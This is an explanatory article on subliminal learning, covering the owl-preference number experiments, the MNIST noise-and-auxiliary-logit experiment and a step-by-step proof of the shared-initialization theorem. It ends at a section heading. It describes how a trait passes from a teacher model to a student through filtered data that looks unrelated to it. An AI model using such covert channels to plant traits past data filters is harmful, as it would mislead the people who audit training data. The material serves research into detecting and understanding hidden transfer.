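# Why a student network picks up its teacher's traits from unrelated data: the shared-initialization theorem

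## Distillation, dark knowledge and the effect to be explained

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one neural network to another through training data unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in July 2025. In their best-known experiment, a language model told to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference for owls. The researchers offered as an explanation a theorem about networks that begin training from identical parameter values. The theorem requires little mathematics and can be introduced with a network far smaller than a language model.

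### A network that reads digits

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, worked with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels by 28. The network takes in the 784 brightness values of a picture and passes them through two layers of 256 units. Every unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A last layer does the same without the cut-off at zero and produces ten scores, one for each digit. These raw scores are the logits. (The network also has three outputs that stand for no digit. They can wait.)

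The network's parameters are its weights and biases, and the ten-digit version has 269,322 of them. We can think of the whole list, written θ, as a single point in a space with that many dimensions, and of training as moving that point.

A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for digit i, the probability of that digit is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

so a logit that exceeds another by 1 gets about 2.7 times its probability. Training also needs a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. For a picture of a 2 the usual loss is −log q₂, which falls towards zero as the network grows more confident in the right answer. Average that over many pictures and the result is a function L(θ) of the parameters alone.

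The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter rises slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Kitkana and Arora's digit reader takes about 250 steps of roughly this kind, each computed on 1,024 pictures.

A network's initialization is the set of parameter values it has before the first training step, which programmers normally draw at random. Two networks with different initializations can reach similar accuracy with very different parameters, because units in the same position in the two networks need not play the same role. Two networks share an initialization when they start with exactly the same parameter values.

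### What the wrong answers carry

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The most accurate systems of the early 2010s were often large networks, or ensembles of networks whose predictions were averaged, and these needed too much computation to serve millions of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to use distillation to transfer the knowledge in these systems to smaller networks. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a small network could learn to imitate an ensemble. Hinton and his co-authors suspected that the idea had been held back because people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network with a different architecture could hold the same knowledge. They proposed to treat the knowledge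 as the function from inputs to outputs, regardless of which parameters compute it.

An ordinary training label is "hard", meaning that a picture of a 2 is labeled as a 2 and every other digit gets zero. A trained teacher gives a "soft" target, a probability for each of the ten digits. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they differ widely. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a BMW, which a good classifier will rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but much more often than for a carrot. Among digits, one handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. Both pictures have the same hard label, but the teacher's outputs show that the first looks more like a 3 than a 7 and the second more like a 7 than a 3.

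There is a snag. Probabilities of a millionth or a billionth hardly affect the loss, so a student would learn almost nothing from them. The remedy is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Raising T flattens the probabilities without changing their order. At T = 20, each probability becomes its twentieth root, rescaled so that they all sum to 1. For the first of those 2s, the digit 3 then has half the probability of the digit 2, and the digit 7 has a little over a third. The student trains on these softened targets at the same temperature, then uses T = 1 after training.

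If the teacher's softened probability for digit i is pᵢ and the student's is qᵢ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where T is the temperature. Every logit therefore receives its own correction on every picture, including the logits of the nine wrong digits. At high temperatures, the correction becomes proportional to the difference between the student's logit and the teacher's, provided each set of logits averages zero. Distillation in that limit is the same as matching logits by least squares, which is what Caruana's group had done.

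Dark knowledge is the information that a teacher's full set of output scores contains beyond its top answer, including the information in the small scores. The term comes from the slides of a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, *Dark knowledge*: "Softened outputs reveal the dark knowledge in the ensemble."

Training on a teacher's soft targets can greatly reduce a student's errors. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher with two layers of 1,200 units on MNIST, using strong regularization and images shifted by up to two pixels in any direction. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units, trained without regularization or shifted images, made 146. When the same small network also had to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The student's training images were not shifted, so whatever the teacher had gained from shifted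 images reached the student through the soft targets.

### Learning a digit without seeing one

Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, the images on which the student learns to imitate the teacher. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3. It therefore recognized about 87% of the 3s without having trained on any.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for the digit 3, the constant it adds to that logit for every picture, was much too low, as one would expect after training on pictures that were never 3s. When the researchers raised only this bias by 3.5, total errors fell to 109, with 14 on the 3s, so the student now classified 98.6% of 3s correctly. Errors on the other nine digits rose slightly, from 73 to 95. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set itself, so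 the corrected figure is slightly optimistic. Because a constant that is the same for every picture contains no information about what a 3 looks like, the student must already have had that information.

A harsher version of the experiment trained the student on only 7s and 8s. About 80% of the test images show other digits, and a network that could answer only 7 or 8 would get all of those wrong. The student got 47.3% of the test wrong, and 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6.

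A student trained on soft targets can learn to recognize a digit that is missing from its training pictures. It could not do so from hard labels, because the target for "3" is zero on a picture of an 8 or any other digit, so every gradient step pushes the logit for "3" down. Under soft targets the push is qᵢ − pᵢ, and its sign depends on the picture. The teacher gives a higher score for "3" to a lopsided 8 whose curves resemble a 3 than to a narrow, upright 8, and the student has to reproduce the difference. Over some 54,000 pictures the student learns which strokes and curves raise the score for "3", and a real 3 has many of them. An unsigned reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, gave the student no hard labels. The student still classified 91.9% of the test 3s correctly before any correction and 97.8% after one, against 97.4% for its teacher.

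This surprising result is still ordinary distillation. The student is trained on pictures of digits, and for each one it receives the teacher's score for "3". Both the inputs and the outputs concern the task on which the researchers later test it. Shared initialization plays no part, because a network with 1,200 units per layer and one with 800 cannot start from the same parameters. The teacher passes on information about digits, which a student of a different shape can use.

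Dark knowledge can include more than resemblance between classes, and researchers still dispute what it consists of. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher on random points with random labels from three classes, so the teacher could only memorize them. A student then trained on the teacher's soft targets for 60% of the points. It gave the memorized label for about 50% of the remaining points, which it had never seen. A student trained on the bare labels managed about 30%, no better than guessing. In some larger experiments the student recovered all the held-out labels, because there were enough soft targets to determine the teacher's whole function. Even so, the student had learned from the teacher's scores for the same three classes on which it was later tested, using inputs of the same kind.

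### The effect in language models

A language model has the same parts on a larger scale. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits), produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and writes by drawing the next token from the resulting probabilities. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text and can then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Two copies of the same base model start fine-tuning with identical parameters, so they share an initialization for that stage of training.

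In the standard experiment, the teacher is a base model with an added instruction, such as "You love owls." Researchers ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. In a typical exchange from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and the owl teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies. Then the researchers ask it for its favorite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports an independent replication with 10,000 examples per teacher and control students trained on the output of a teacher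 with no such instruction. It confirmed the effect but found that it varied by trait and model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student of a teacher primed with Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control, but students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the controls did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

A student from a different base model generally acquires the preference only weakly or not at all. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this difference using number sequences and versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, by a median of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had different initial values and had read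 their pretraining text in a different order, the student exceeded every control in only 19% of runs, and the median gain was under one point.

### Why dark knowledge is not enough

In one sense, this must be dark knowledge again. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) points out that the instruction to love an animal has to shift the teacher's probabilities for numbers, or training on the numbers could have no effect. The student in the number experiment sees only numbers drawn from those probabilities, but ten thousand examples are enough to estimate them fairly well.

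By the reasoning that explains the missing digit, a student trained on numbers should learn nothing about owls. A teacher's score for "3" on a picture of an 8 contains information about 3s, but the numbers 654, 823, 571 do not appear to contain information about owls. The word "owl" is also never the correct next token in the student's data, so training always pushes its logit directly downwards, as it would for "3" under hard labels.

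The limited evidence favors the view that a teacher's numbers carry its trait through accidental links, specific to one network's parameters, rather than through a meaning that people overlook. Hadley and Gultepe call links through meaning semantic, and give the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because cats have nine lives. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a panda teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance, though such a simple classifier could have missed a subtler pattern. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should blur semantic links and so weaken the transfer, but the transfer grew stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. They don't claim this proves that accidental links explain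 all of the transfer. But a semantic link should also survive a change of base model better than the Pythia figures suggest.

According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the central mystery of the subject is how meaningless data can pass on a meaningful trait. A digit-reading version of the experiment isolates the question better, because the student sees only random noise and imitates only outputs that stand for no digit. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that results like these challenge the assumption behind conventional distillation, that knowledge travels mainly through supervision relevant to the task. Dark knowledge about the task cannot fully explain the transfer when neither the inputs nor the outputs concern the task.

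Hinton and his co-authors made progress by ignoring a network's parameters and focusing on the function they compute, and their students learned from teachers of a different size. But subliminal learning in language models is strongest when teacher and student start with the same parameters, which is hard to explain if only the function matters. The theorem therefore concerns parameters. As *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates it, a single gradient step from a shared initialization towards any of the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the direction in which the teacher moved.

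## The theorem and its proof

Alex Cloud and colleagues proved the theorem for a teacher that moves only a short way from the shared initialization and a student that takes one small gradient step to imitate it. Whatever inputs the student trains on, its step either has a component in the direction the teacher moved or is perpendicular to that direction. If the teacher also moved by a single gradient step, imitation lowers the student's loss on the teacher's training objective or leaves it unchanged.

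In symbols, let θ₀ be the shared starting point and θ₁ the teacher's parameters after its training. The teacher displacement is D = θ₁ − θ₀. Let Δ be the student's first step. The theorem is then

D · Δ ≥ 0.

The dot stands for the inner product. To compute it, we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. The total is positive when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, zero when the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and negative when it is larger.

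### Proof for squared error

Write f(x; θ) for the outputs that the student has to imitate on an input x. They can be all of the network's outputs or only some of them. The imitation loss is half the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, averaged over the inputs. Its gradient at the shared start is

∇L(θ₀) = average of J(x)ᵀ [f(x; θ₀) − f(x; θ₁)].

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for every output and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one parameter changes. The superscript ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps the matrix's rows and columns. J(x)ᵀ converts errors in the outputs into corrections to the parameters.

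The shared start matters because of the bracket. Since the teacher also began at θ₀, the difference between the two networks' outputs is exactly the change that the teacher's training made to its outputs. For a small D, the Jacobian predicts that change:

f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ J(x) D.

The student's step, with learning rate η, is therefore

Δ = −η ∇L(θ₀) ≈ η F D, where F = average of J(x)ᵀ J(x).

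Now take the inner product with D:

D · Δ ≈ η Dᵀ F D = η × average of |J(x) D|².

The last expression is an average of squared lengths, so it cannot be negative, which completes the proof. Brockers and colleagues derive the theorem this way, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the same formula for the first step.

Multiplying by F shrinks the parts of D that barely affect the imitated outputs and magnifies the parts that affect them strongly. The student therefore usually starts in a different direction from the teacher, but the angle between the two directions stays below 90 degrees.

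### An example with two parameters

The approximations above are exact for a network with parameters (a, b) that outputs ax₁ + bx₂ on the input (x₁, x₂), because its Jacobian with respect to the parameters is (x₁, x₂) whatever a and b are.

Both networks start with weights (0, 0). The teacher trains on the input (2, 1), where the right answer is 1. It outputs 0, so its loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its weights to (0.2, 0.1), which is also D.

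The student never trains on the input (2, 1) or its answer. It imitates the teacher on (1, −1), where the teacher now outputs 0.1 and the student still outputs 0. A step of size 0.5 takes the student to (0.05, −0.05). The inner product of this step with D is 0.005, which matches the formula's value of 0.5 times the square of 0.1. The student's distance from the teacher falls from 0.224 to 0.212. On the teacher's task, the student's output rises from 0 to 0.05 and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.451.

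The student's b, one of its two parameters, fell while the teacher's b rose. The theorem allows this because it concerns only the sum over all the parameters.

### Softmax outputs

Most students imitate probabilities rather than raw scores, so the correction to their logits is again p − q, the teacher's probabilities minus the student's (at temperature 1). For a small teacher displacement,

p − q ≈ H J D, where H = diag(q) − qqᵀ.

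Here diag(q) is the matrix with the student's probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H converts small changes in the logits into changes in the probabilities. The student's first step becomes η times the average of JᵀHJ, multiplied by D (Madl, 2026, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*).

The sign survives because H is positive semi-definite, meaning that vᵀHv is never negative for any list of numbers v. With v = JD, the list of changes in the logits,

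vᵀHv = Σᵢ qᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ qᵢvᵢ)²,

which is the variance of those changes, weighted by the student's probabilities. It is zero only when every logit changes by the same amount, and such a change leaves the probabilities as they were. The variance is also small when the student is nearly certain of one answer. With two possible answers, the weight on the squared difference between their changes is q(1 − q), or 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99 to 1.

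### Any inputs, and the exception

The theorem holds for any input distribution. Each input x contributes a term |J(x)D|² to the average, and no term is negative, so no choice or mixture of inputs can reverse the sign. The inputs still affect how far the student moves along D, because they determine F.

In the two-parameter example, imitation on the teacher's own training input (2, 1) contributes 0.25 per unit of step size, while imitation on (1, −1) contributes 0.01. The input (1, −3) also contributes 0.01, although the teacher's output there is negative. On (1, −2) the teacher outputs 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, as it did before training, so the student already matches it and learns nothing.

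That last input is the exception in the theorem. If J(x)D = 0 on every input, the teacher's movement has no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates, and any step that remains is at right angles to D. According to Brockers and colleagues, random-noise inputs almost never satisfy this condition exactly. Displacements that barely affect the imitated outputs are easier to find. A student that imitates ten outputs on a single picture has a Jacobian with ten rows, so in the 269,322-parameter digit reader, at least 269,312 independent directions have no first-order effect on those outputs. More pictures reduce that number, but Zhang and Chen point out that the Jacobian can remain badly rank-deficient even with a great many, because different inputs can constrain the same few directions.

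### Why the teacher's own loss falls

So far the result concerns the teacher's parameters, and a trait is a matter of behavior. To connect the two, suppose the teacher took one gradient step with learning rate ε on its own loss, L_task. Then D = −ε∇L_task(θ₀), so the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared start is −D/ε. When the student takes its step Δ, that loss changes by approximately

∇L_task(θ₀) · Δ = −(D · Δ)/ε ≤ 0.

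In the example, this predicts a fall of 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. The actual fall was 0.049, slightly less because the loss is not linear. Kitkana and Arora describe the same fact as gradient alignment. The inner product of the student's imitation gradient with the gradient of the trait's loss is positive, so a gradient step that reduces one loss also reduces the other.

Li and colleagues reach this conclusion by tracking outputs instead of parameters, which makes it easier to see why irrelevant inputs work. Let M be the overlap between the Jacobian on the teacher's training example and the Jacobian on the student's imitation input. Training the teacher changes its output on the imitation input through M, and training the student to imitate that output changes the student's output on the teacher's task through M again. The product MMᵀ is positive semi-definite, so the second step undoes any reversal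 introduced by the first.

For example, the input (1, −3) has an overlap of 2 − 3 = −1 with the teacher's training input (2, 1), so when the teacher learned to raise its output on (2, 1), its output on (1, −3) fell to −0.1. A student that lowers its output on (1, −3) therefore raises its output on (2, 1).

This second guarantee does not hold for a teacher that has taken many steps. Its total displacement D need not point in the direction of steepest descent at θ₀, and F turns the student's step further. The step can then have a positive component along D and still increase the teacher's loss. Li and colleagues consider the one-step teacher useful for showing the mechanism, but not a description of training in practice.

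### Nearer parameters, different behavior

The student in the example ended up nearer to the teacher and better at the teacher's task, but it moved away from the teacher on the input (0, 1). The teacher outputs 0.1 there, while the student's output went from 0 to −0.05, so the gap grew from 0.1 to 0.15. By imitating the teacher on (1, −1), the student could learn only about the difference between the two parameters. It brought its own difference closer to the teacher's by lowering the second parameter, which the teacher had raised.

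Something similar can keep a trait from transferring even when the student fits the teacher's outputs. Zhang and Chen trained each network to recognize both digits and clothes, then made a teacher by continuing the training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student began as a copy of the correctly trained network and imitated only the teacher's digit logits on pictures of digits. The researchers estimated how much of the displacement relevant to the swap a student could recover from those logits. In two small convolutional networks, which scan a picture patch by patch, the estimate was almost zero, and the students did not acquire the swap. In a very narrow fully connected network, the estimate was about 11%, and the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher did. In a simulated quantum network, the corresponding figures were 73% and 95%. Every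 student shared its teacher's starting point, so the large differences came from how much information about the swap the digit logits contained.

### What each premise does

The proof relies on the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. If the student starts elsewhere, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's no longer comes only from what the teacher learned. Let E be the vector from the student's start to the teacher's. In a network with a constant Jacobian, such as the one in the example, the inner product becomes η(DᵀFD + DᵀFE), and the added term DᵀFE can be positive or negative.

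A student that starts at (0.5, 0) already solves the teacher's task perfectly, with an output of 1 on (2, 1). On (1, −1) it outputs 0.5 and the teacher outputs 0.1, so a step of size 0.5 moves the student to (0.3, 0.2). The inner product of this move with D is −0.02, and the student's task loss rises from 0 to 0.02. Its distance to the teacher falls from 0.316 to 0.141, but it approaches from a different side, and the teacher is worse at the task than it is. In an ordinary network, the Jacobians at two different starts also differ, so the student isn't guaranteed even to get closer to the teacher. When Madl paired digit-reading students with teachers from other starts, the overlaps were zero or negative in every direction he tested, and the students' accuracy stayed at chance.

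Brockers and colleagues analyzed an intermediate case where the student's copy of the final-layer weights that produce the imitated outputs contains random noise. The matrix between D and the student's step is then no longer symmetric, and the inner product can turn negative. For small noise, the average cosine of the angle between the two networks' movements shrinks by at least a factor of √(1 + r²), where r is the size of the noise relative to the weights. Noise half as large as the weights would reduce the alignment by about a tenth. A different start removes the guarantee but does not rule out transfer, so the weak transfer between differently initialized Pythia models does not contradict the theorem.

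The proof assumes that the teacher's displacement is small, so that the change the Jacobian predicts in the teacher's outputs can replace the actual change. Without that replacement, D · Δ is η times the average inner product of the predicted and actual changes, which can be negative if the teacher moves far enough. For example, suppose a network has one parameter θ and outputs θ − θ² on every input, and the teacher and student both start at θ = 0. The output rises with θ near 0, so if the teacher moves to 0.1, its output rises and the student's step increases θ. If the teacher moves to 2 instead, it outputs −2, and the student's step decreases θ, moving the student away from the teacher.

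For networks that classify digits, the theorem's formula seems to hold even when the teacher has moved some distance from the shared start. Madl trained teachers for one, five and ten passes through their data, and each time the student's movement along D was within about 1% of the formula's prediction. The direction of the student's whole step fitted less well for teachers that had moved further, with the cosine between the actual step and FD falling from 0.98 to 0.87. Zhang and Chen still advise reading the theorem as a statement about networks near the shared start.

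The student's step must be small, because a positive inner product guarantees only that the student starts off toward the teacher rather than away from it. With a step size of 2 instead of 0.5, the student in the example would land at (0.2, −0.2), which is 0.3 from the teacher and farther away than it started. Under the linear approximation, a step along FD reduces the distance whenever η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest factor by which F stretches any vector. Here λ is 2, so the limit is 1. Reducing the teacher's loss requires a separate limit on the step size, because the loss's curvature adds a term that grows with the square of the step. The proof covers only the first step, because after that the student is no longer at θ₀.

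The student needs the teacher's actual scores or probabilities, or an unbiased sample from them. A language model that trains on sampled numbers receives one token at a time, but the average correction over many samples is still p − q, so the theorem holds on average, with noise in any finite dataset. The theorem does not hold for a student that is given only the teacher's top answer. That student would become more confident in the answer even if the teacher had never trained and D were zero, so its step does not measure what the teacher learned. In experiments with Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that students needed fewer training steps to pick up a preference from full probabilities than from sampled numbers.

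The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but most of the experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the correction to each parameter according to the recent history of its gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes both methods with one formula that multiplies the gradient by a matrix P. In plain gradient descent, P leaves the gradient unchanged. In Adam, it scales each parameter's correction by a different factor, which changes during training. With Adam, the inner product becomes η DᵀPFD, which can be negative.

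Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same amount, keeping only the sign of each correction. On the input (1, −3), plain gradient descent moves the student in the direction (−1, 3), which has a positive inner product with D, but Adam moves it in the direction (−1, 1), which has a negative one. With a learning rate of 0.05, Adam's step raises the student's loss on the teacher's task from 0.5 to 0.551. The guarantee about the loss would hold if the teacher had taken its single step with the same fixed P, but Adam computes P from each network's own gradients.

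Momentum, which Adam also uses, makes each update depend partly on earlier gradients. This doesn't affect the first step, when there are no earlier gradients, but Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, showed that it matters on later steps. Xu copied only the momentum values from a student of an owl-loving teacher into a matched student of a neutral one. The second student's parameters and outputs were unchanged at first, but began to diverge as training continued on data from neither teacher. Plain gradient descent has no momentum, so the teacher's influence goes straight into the parameters.

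Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer matters in language models. Blank and colleagues trained students with plain stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. These students reached about as low a training loss as students trained with Adam, but they did not acquire the trait. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with the plain method in Pythia-160M, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. Their result suggests that the learning rate was at least part of the obstacle, although their model was far smaller than Blank and colleagues'. Transfer has been easiest to produce with Adam, which the theorem does not cover.

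## Learning digits from noise: the MNIST experiment

Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier has ten digit logits and three auxiliary logits. The auxiliary logits don't represent any digit and aren't used in the teacher's training. Alex Cloud and colleagues used such a network to illustrate their theorem. The student is trained to match only the teacher's auxiliary logits, and only on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognize handwritten digits.

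### The experiment step by step

Each run starts with two identical copies of a randomly initialized network. One copy, the teacher, is trained for five epochs on 50,000 labeled images of digits, with a loss that depends only on the ten digit logits. The other copy, the student, keeps its initial weights while the teacher trains.

Kitkana and Arora then generate 60,000 images that look like television static by giving each of the 784 pixels a random brightness. The teacher computes its three auxiliary logits for every image, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The student learns to reproduce those probabilities over five passes through the images, about 300 gradient steps. Its digit logits never enter its loss, so the weights that produce them keep their random starting values. The researchers then test the student on the 10,000 MNIST test images, taking the digit with the highest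 logit as its answer.

Guessing would score about 10%. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the students averaged 55.28%. The worst scored 26.31% and the best 76.04%.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, obtained an average of 54.3% over five seeds, using 512 units in each hidden layer and no biases. Two other sets of seeds in the same paper averaged 42.3% and 64.3%, so the choice of seeds could explain a gap of ten points between two small experiments. Blank and colleagues found that the effect also appears with plain stochastic gradient descent, the kind of optimizer the theorem assumes, although that optimizer did not transfer a trait in their language models.

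Hinton's student never saw a 3, but it saw thousands of other digits, along with the teacher's score for "3" on each. Here the student sees only static and receives none of the teacher's digit scores. For each image, it receives three probabilities, only two of which are independent because they sum to 1. That gives 120,000 independent numbers in all, which alone are too few to determine the network's 270,093 parameters.

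### How static can carry information about digits

All thirteen logits are weighted sums of the same 256 numbers, the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a bias. The weights that produce the digit logits are called the class head, and those that produce the auxiliary logits are called the auxiliary head. Training the teacher on digits leaves its auxiliary head unchanged, because the auxiliary logits don't affect the loss. But training changes the hidden layers, which changes the auxiliary logits on all images, including static. To reproduce this change, the student has to alter its own hidden layers, which also changes the inputs to its class head.

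A network with a single hidden value, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show this. Its digit output is h, its auxiliary output is −2h, and both heads stay fixed. As in the earlier two-parameter example, the teacher and student both start with hidden weights (0, 0), and training on the input (2, 1) with target 1 moves the teacher's weights to (0.2, 0.1). On the "static" input (1, 1), the teacher's auxiliary output is then −0.6. One student step of size 0.05 towards that value moves the student's weights to (0.06, 0.06), which raises its digit output on (2, 1) from 0 to 0.18.

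The auxiliary weight of −2 was an arbitrary choice. Its minus sign cancels because the weight is multiplied in twice, once when the teacher's hidden value becomes an auxiliary output and again when the student's error passes back to its hidden weights. But the two networks need the same auxiliary weight. If the student's were 2 while the teacher's was −2, the student would move to (−0.06, −0.06) and learn the opposite of the task.

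Li and colleagues derived the general formula for one teacher step of size ε on a digit picture x and one student step of size η on a noise image n. Write C for the class head and A for the auxiliary head. Let K = J(x)J(n)ᵀ, where J is now the Jacobian of the last hidden layer's values with respect to the parameters below it. K measures how much a parameter change that alters the hidden values on n also alters them on x. The student's digit logits on x then change by

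Δz ≈ ηε (C K Aᵀ)(A Kᵀ Cᵀ)(y − q),

where y is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and q is the list of probabilities that the network gives the digits at the shared start.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The correction y − q passes back through the class head into the hidden layers, K maps it to the noise image, and A turns it into a change in the teacher's auxiliary logits. When the student imitates that change, the effect travels back along the same route to the student's digit logits. The heads share no weights, so the hidden layers are the only route between them. The first bracket is the overlap M from the proof and the second is its transpose, so the change in the digit logits cannot point away from the correct answer.

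Li and colleagues tested this with a smaller network, which had one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary logits. Their ordinary student scored 75.16%. When they froze both heads and trained only the hidden layer, it scored 73.11%. When they froze the hidden layer and trained only the auxiliary head, it scored 8.37%, the same as the untrained network, because nothing that affects the digit logits had changed.

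In Chauhan and Shah's network, most of the necessary learning takes place in the first layer of weights. Freezing that layer cut the student's accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer lowered it by about four points, which is within the noise. Blank and colleagues trained only the biases and reached about 10% accuracy, so the student has to change how its units respond to an image, not just add a constant to each unit.

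### How many outputs, and which inputs

The product AᵀA in the middle of the formula has rank at most equal to the number of auxiliary logits. With only a few logits, most directions among the hidden values don't affect what the student imitates. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' students improved steeply with more auxiliary logits, then leveled off somewhere between five and ten. Even with many more, they reached only about 83% accuracy.

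However, that limit applies to one noise image at a time, and more images can supply the missing directions. Brockers and colleagues trained students to match a single auxiliary logit by squared error, and accuracy reached about 83% with enough noise images. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding auxiliary logits could not raise accuracy above about 29%.

Li and colleagues compared five kinds of input and found that noise also works better than pictures of digits. Uniform and Gaussian noise gave the highest accuracy, followed by real MNIST pictures, while pictures with shuffled pixels or a single constant gray did worse still or failed. Their explanation is that noise stimulates the hidden layers in all directions, while real pictures vary in only a few. This is plausible, but the formula alone doesn't establish it, because digit pictures should overlap strongly with other digit pictures.

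Madl compared 54 kinds of noise and found a more precise predictor, the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and the teacher displacement. The theorem guarantees only that this cosine is not negative. Researchers can compute it before training the student, and its size had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's final accuracy. Students trained on noise containing only fine detail reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% predicted from that noise's cosine of 0.056. Madl had expected this noise to transfer little, since digits are made of smooth strokes.

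With a cosine of 0.056, the first step is far better aligned with the teacher displacement than chance, though still almost perpendicular to it. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Noise dominated by one overall brightness level produced large gradients but little transfer. When Madl gradually replaced it with ordinary static of the same strength, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

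### Which parts of the starting point have to match

In the theorem, the starting point is a single list of parameters. Brockers and colleagues divided these parameters into the hidden layers, the auxiliary head and the class head, and gave the student new random values for one part at a time. Their networks had the same hidden layers as Kitkana and Arora's, and they ran each test with 20 seeds.

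Giving the student new random values in its first hidden layer, its second or both made transfer less efficient but did not prevent it if the network had enough auxiliary logits. A student with different hidden layers can still learn to match its teacher's hidden values, but only in the directions that affect the auxiliary logits. The researchers estimate that the strength of the digit signal falls to roughly the ratio of auxiliary logits to hidden values. With 256 hidden values, that is about 4% for ten auxiliary logits and 20% for fifty.

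Under the best conditions the researchers tried, students with re-randomized hidden layers averaged 96.82% accuracy on the test images, against 96.86% for their teachers. Each network had 500 auxiliary logits, the student trained on five million noise images, and the researchers froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head to keep them matched. This setup gives the student a lot of information. The auxiliary logits are weighted sums, with known weights, of the 256 values in the teacher's last hidden layer, and 500 such sums are generally enough to recover all 256 values. However, the student is trained on this information only for noise images and has to extend what it learns to digits.

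The two networks don't need the same architecture. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and a convolutional student, also learned as long as they had the teacher's two heads. The convolutional student learned better from noise with smooth patches than from noise with independent pixels, which barely activates its filters. The student's capacity also matters. Students with a very narrow first layer could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and those with a very wide one fitted the particular noise images without learning the general pattern.

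The auxiliary head matters much more. Re-randomizing it strongly suppressed transfer, for the reason illustrated by the example with weights 2 and −2. Chauhan and Shah found a milder effect in their network, a drop from 64.3% to 38.0%. Brockers and colleagues explain how some transfer can remain. The auxiliary head learns along with the rest of the student, and training pulls it back towards the teacher's, but only if the hidden layers started out the same.

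Re-randomizing the class head reduced average accuracy to chance for every number of auxiliary logits, and Brockers and colleagues proved that this must happen. Training never updates the student's class head, so if its weights are random and independent of the teacher's, every assignment of its ten rows to the ten digits is equally likely. The right row therefore gives the highest score one time in ten on average, even if the student's hidden layers are exact copies of the teacher's.

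A student that scores near 10% may therefore have learned to separate all ten digits perfectly but attached the wrong names to them. If the names are shuffled at random among the digits, about a quarter of such students will get at least two right by chance and score 20% or more.

### Why other experiments pointed to the whole starting point

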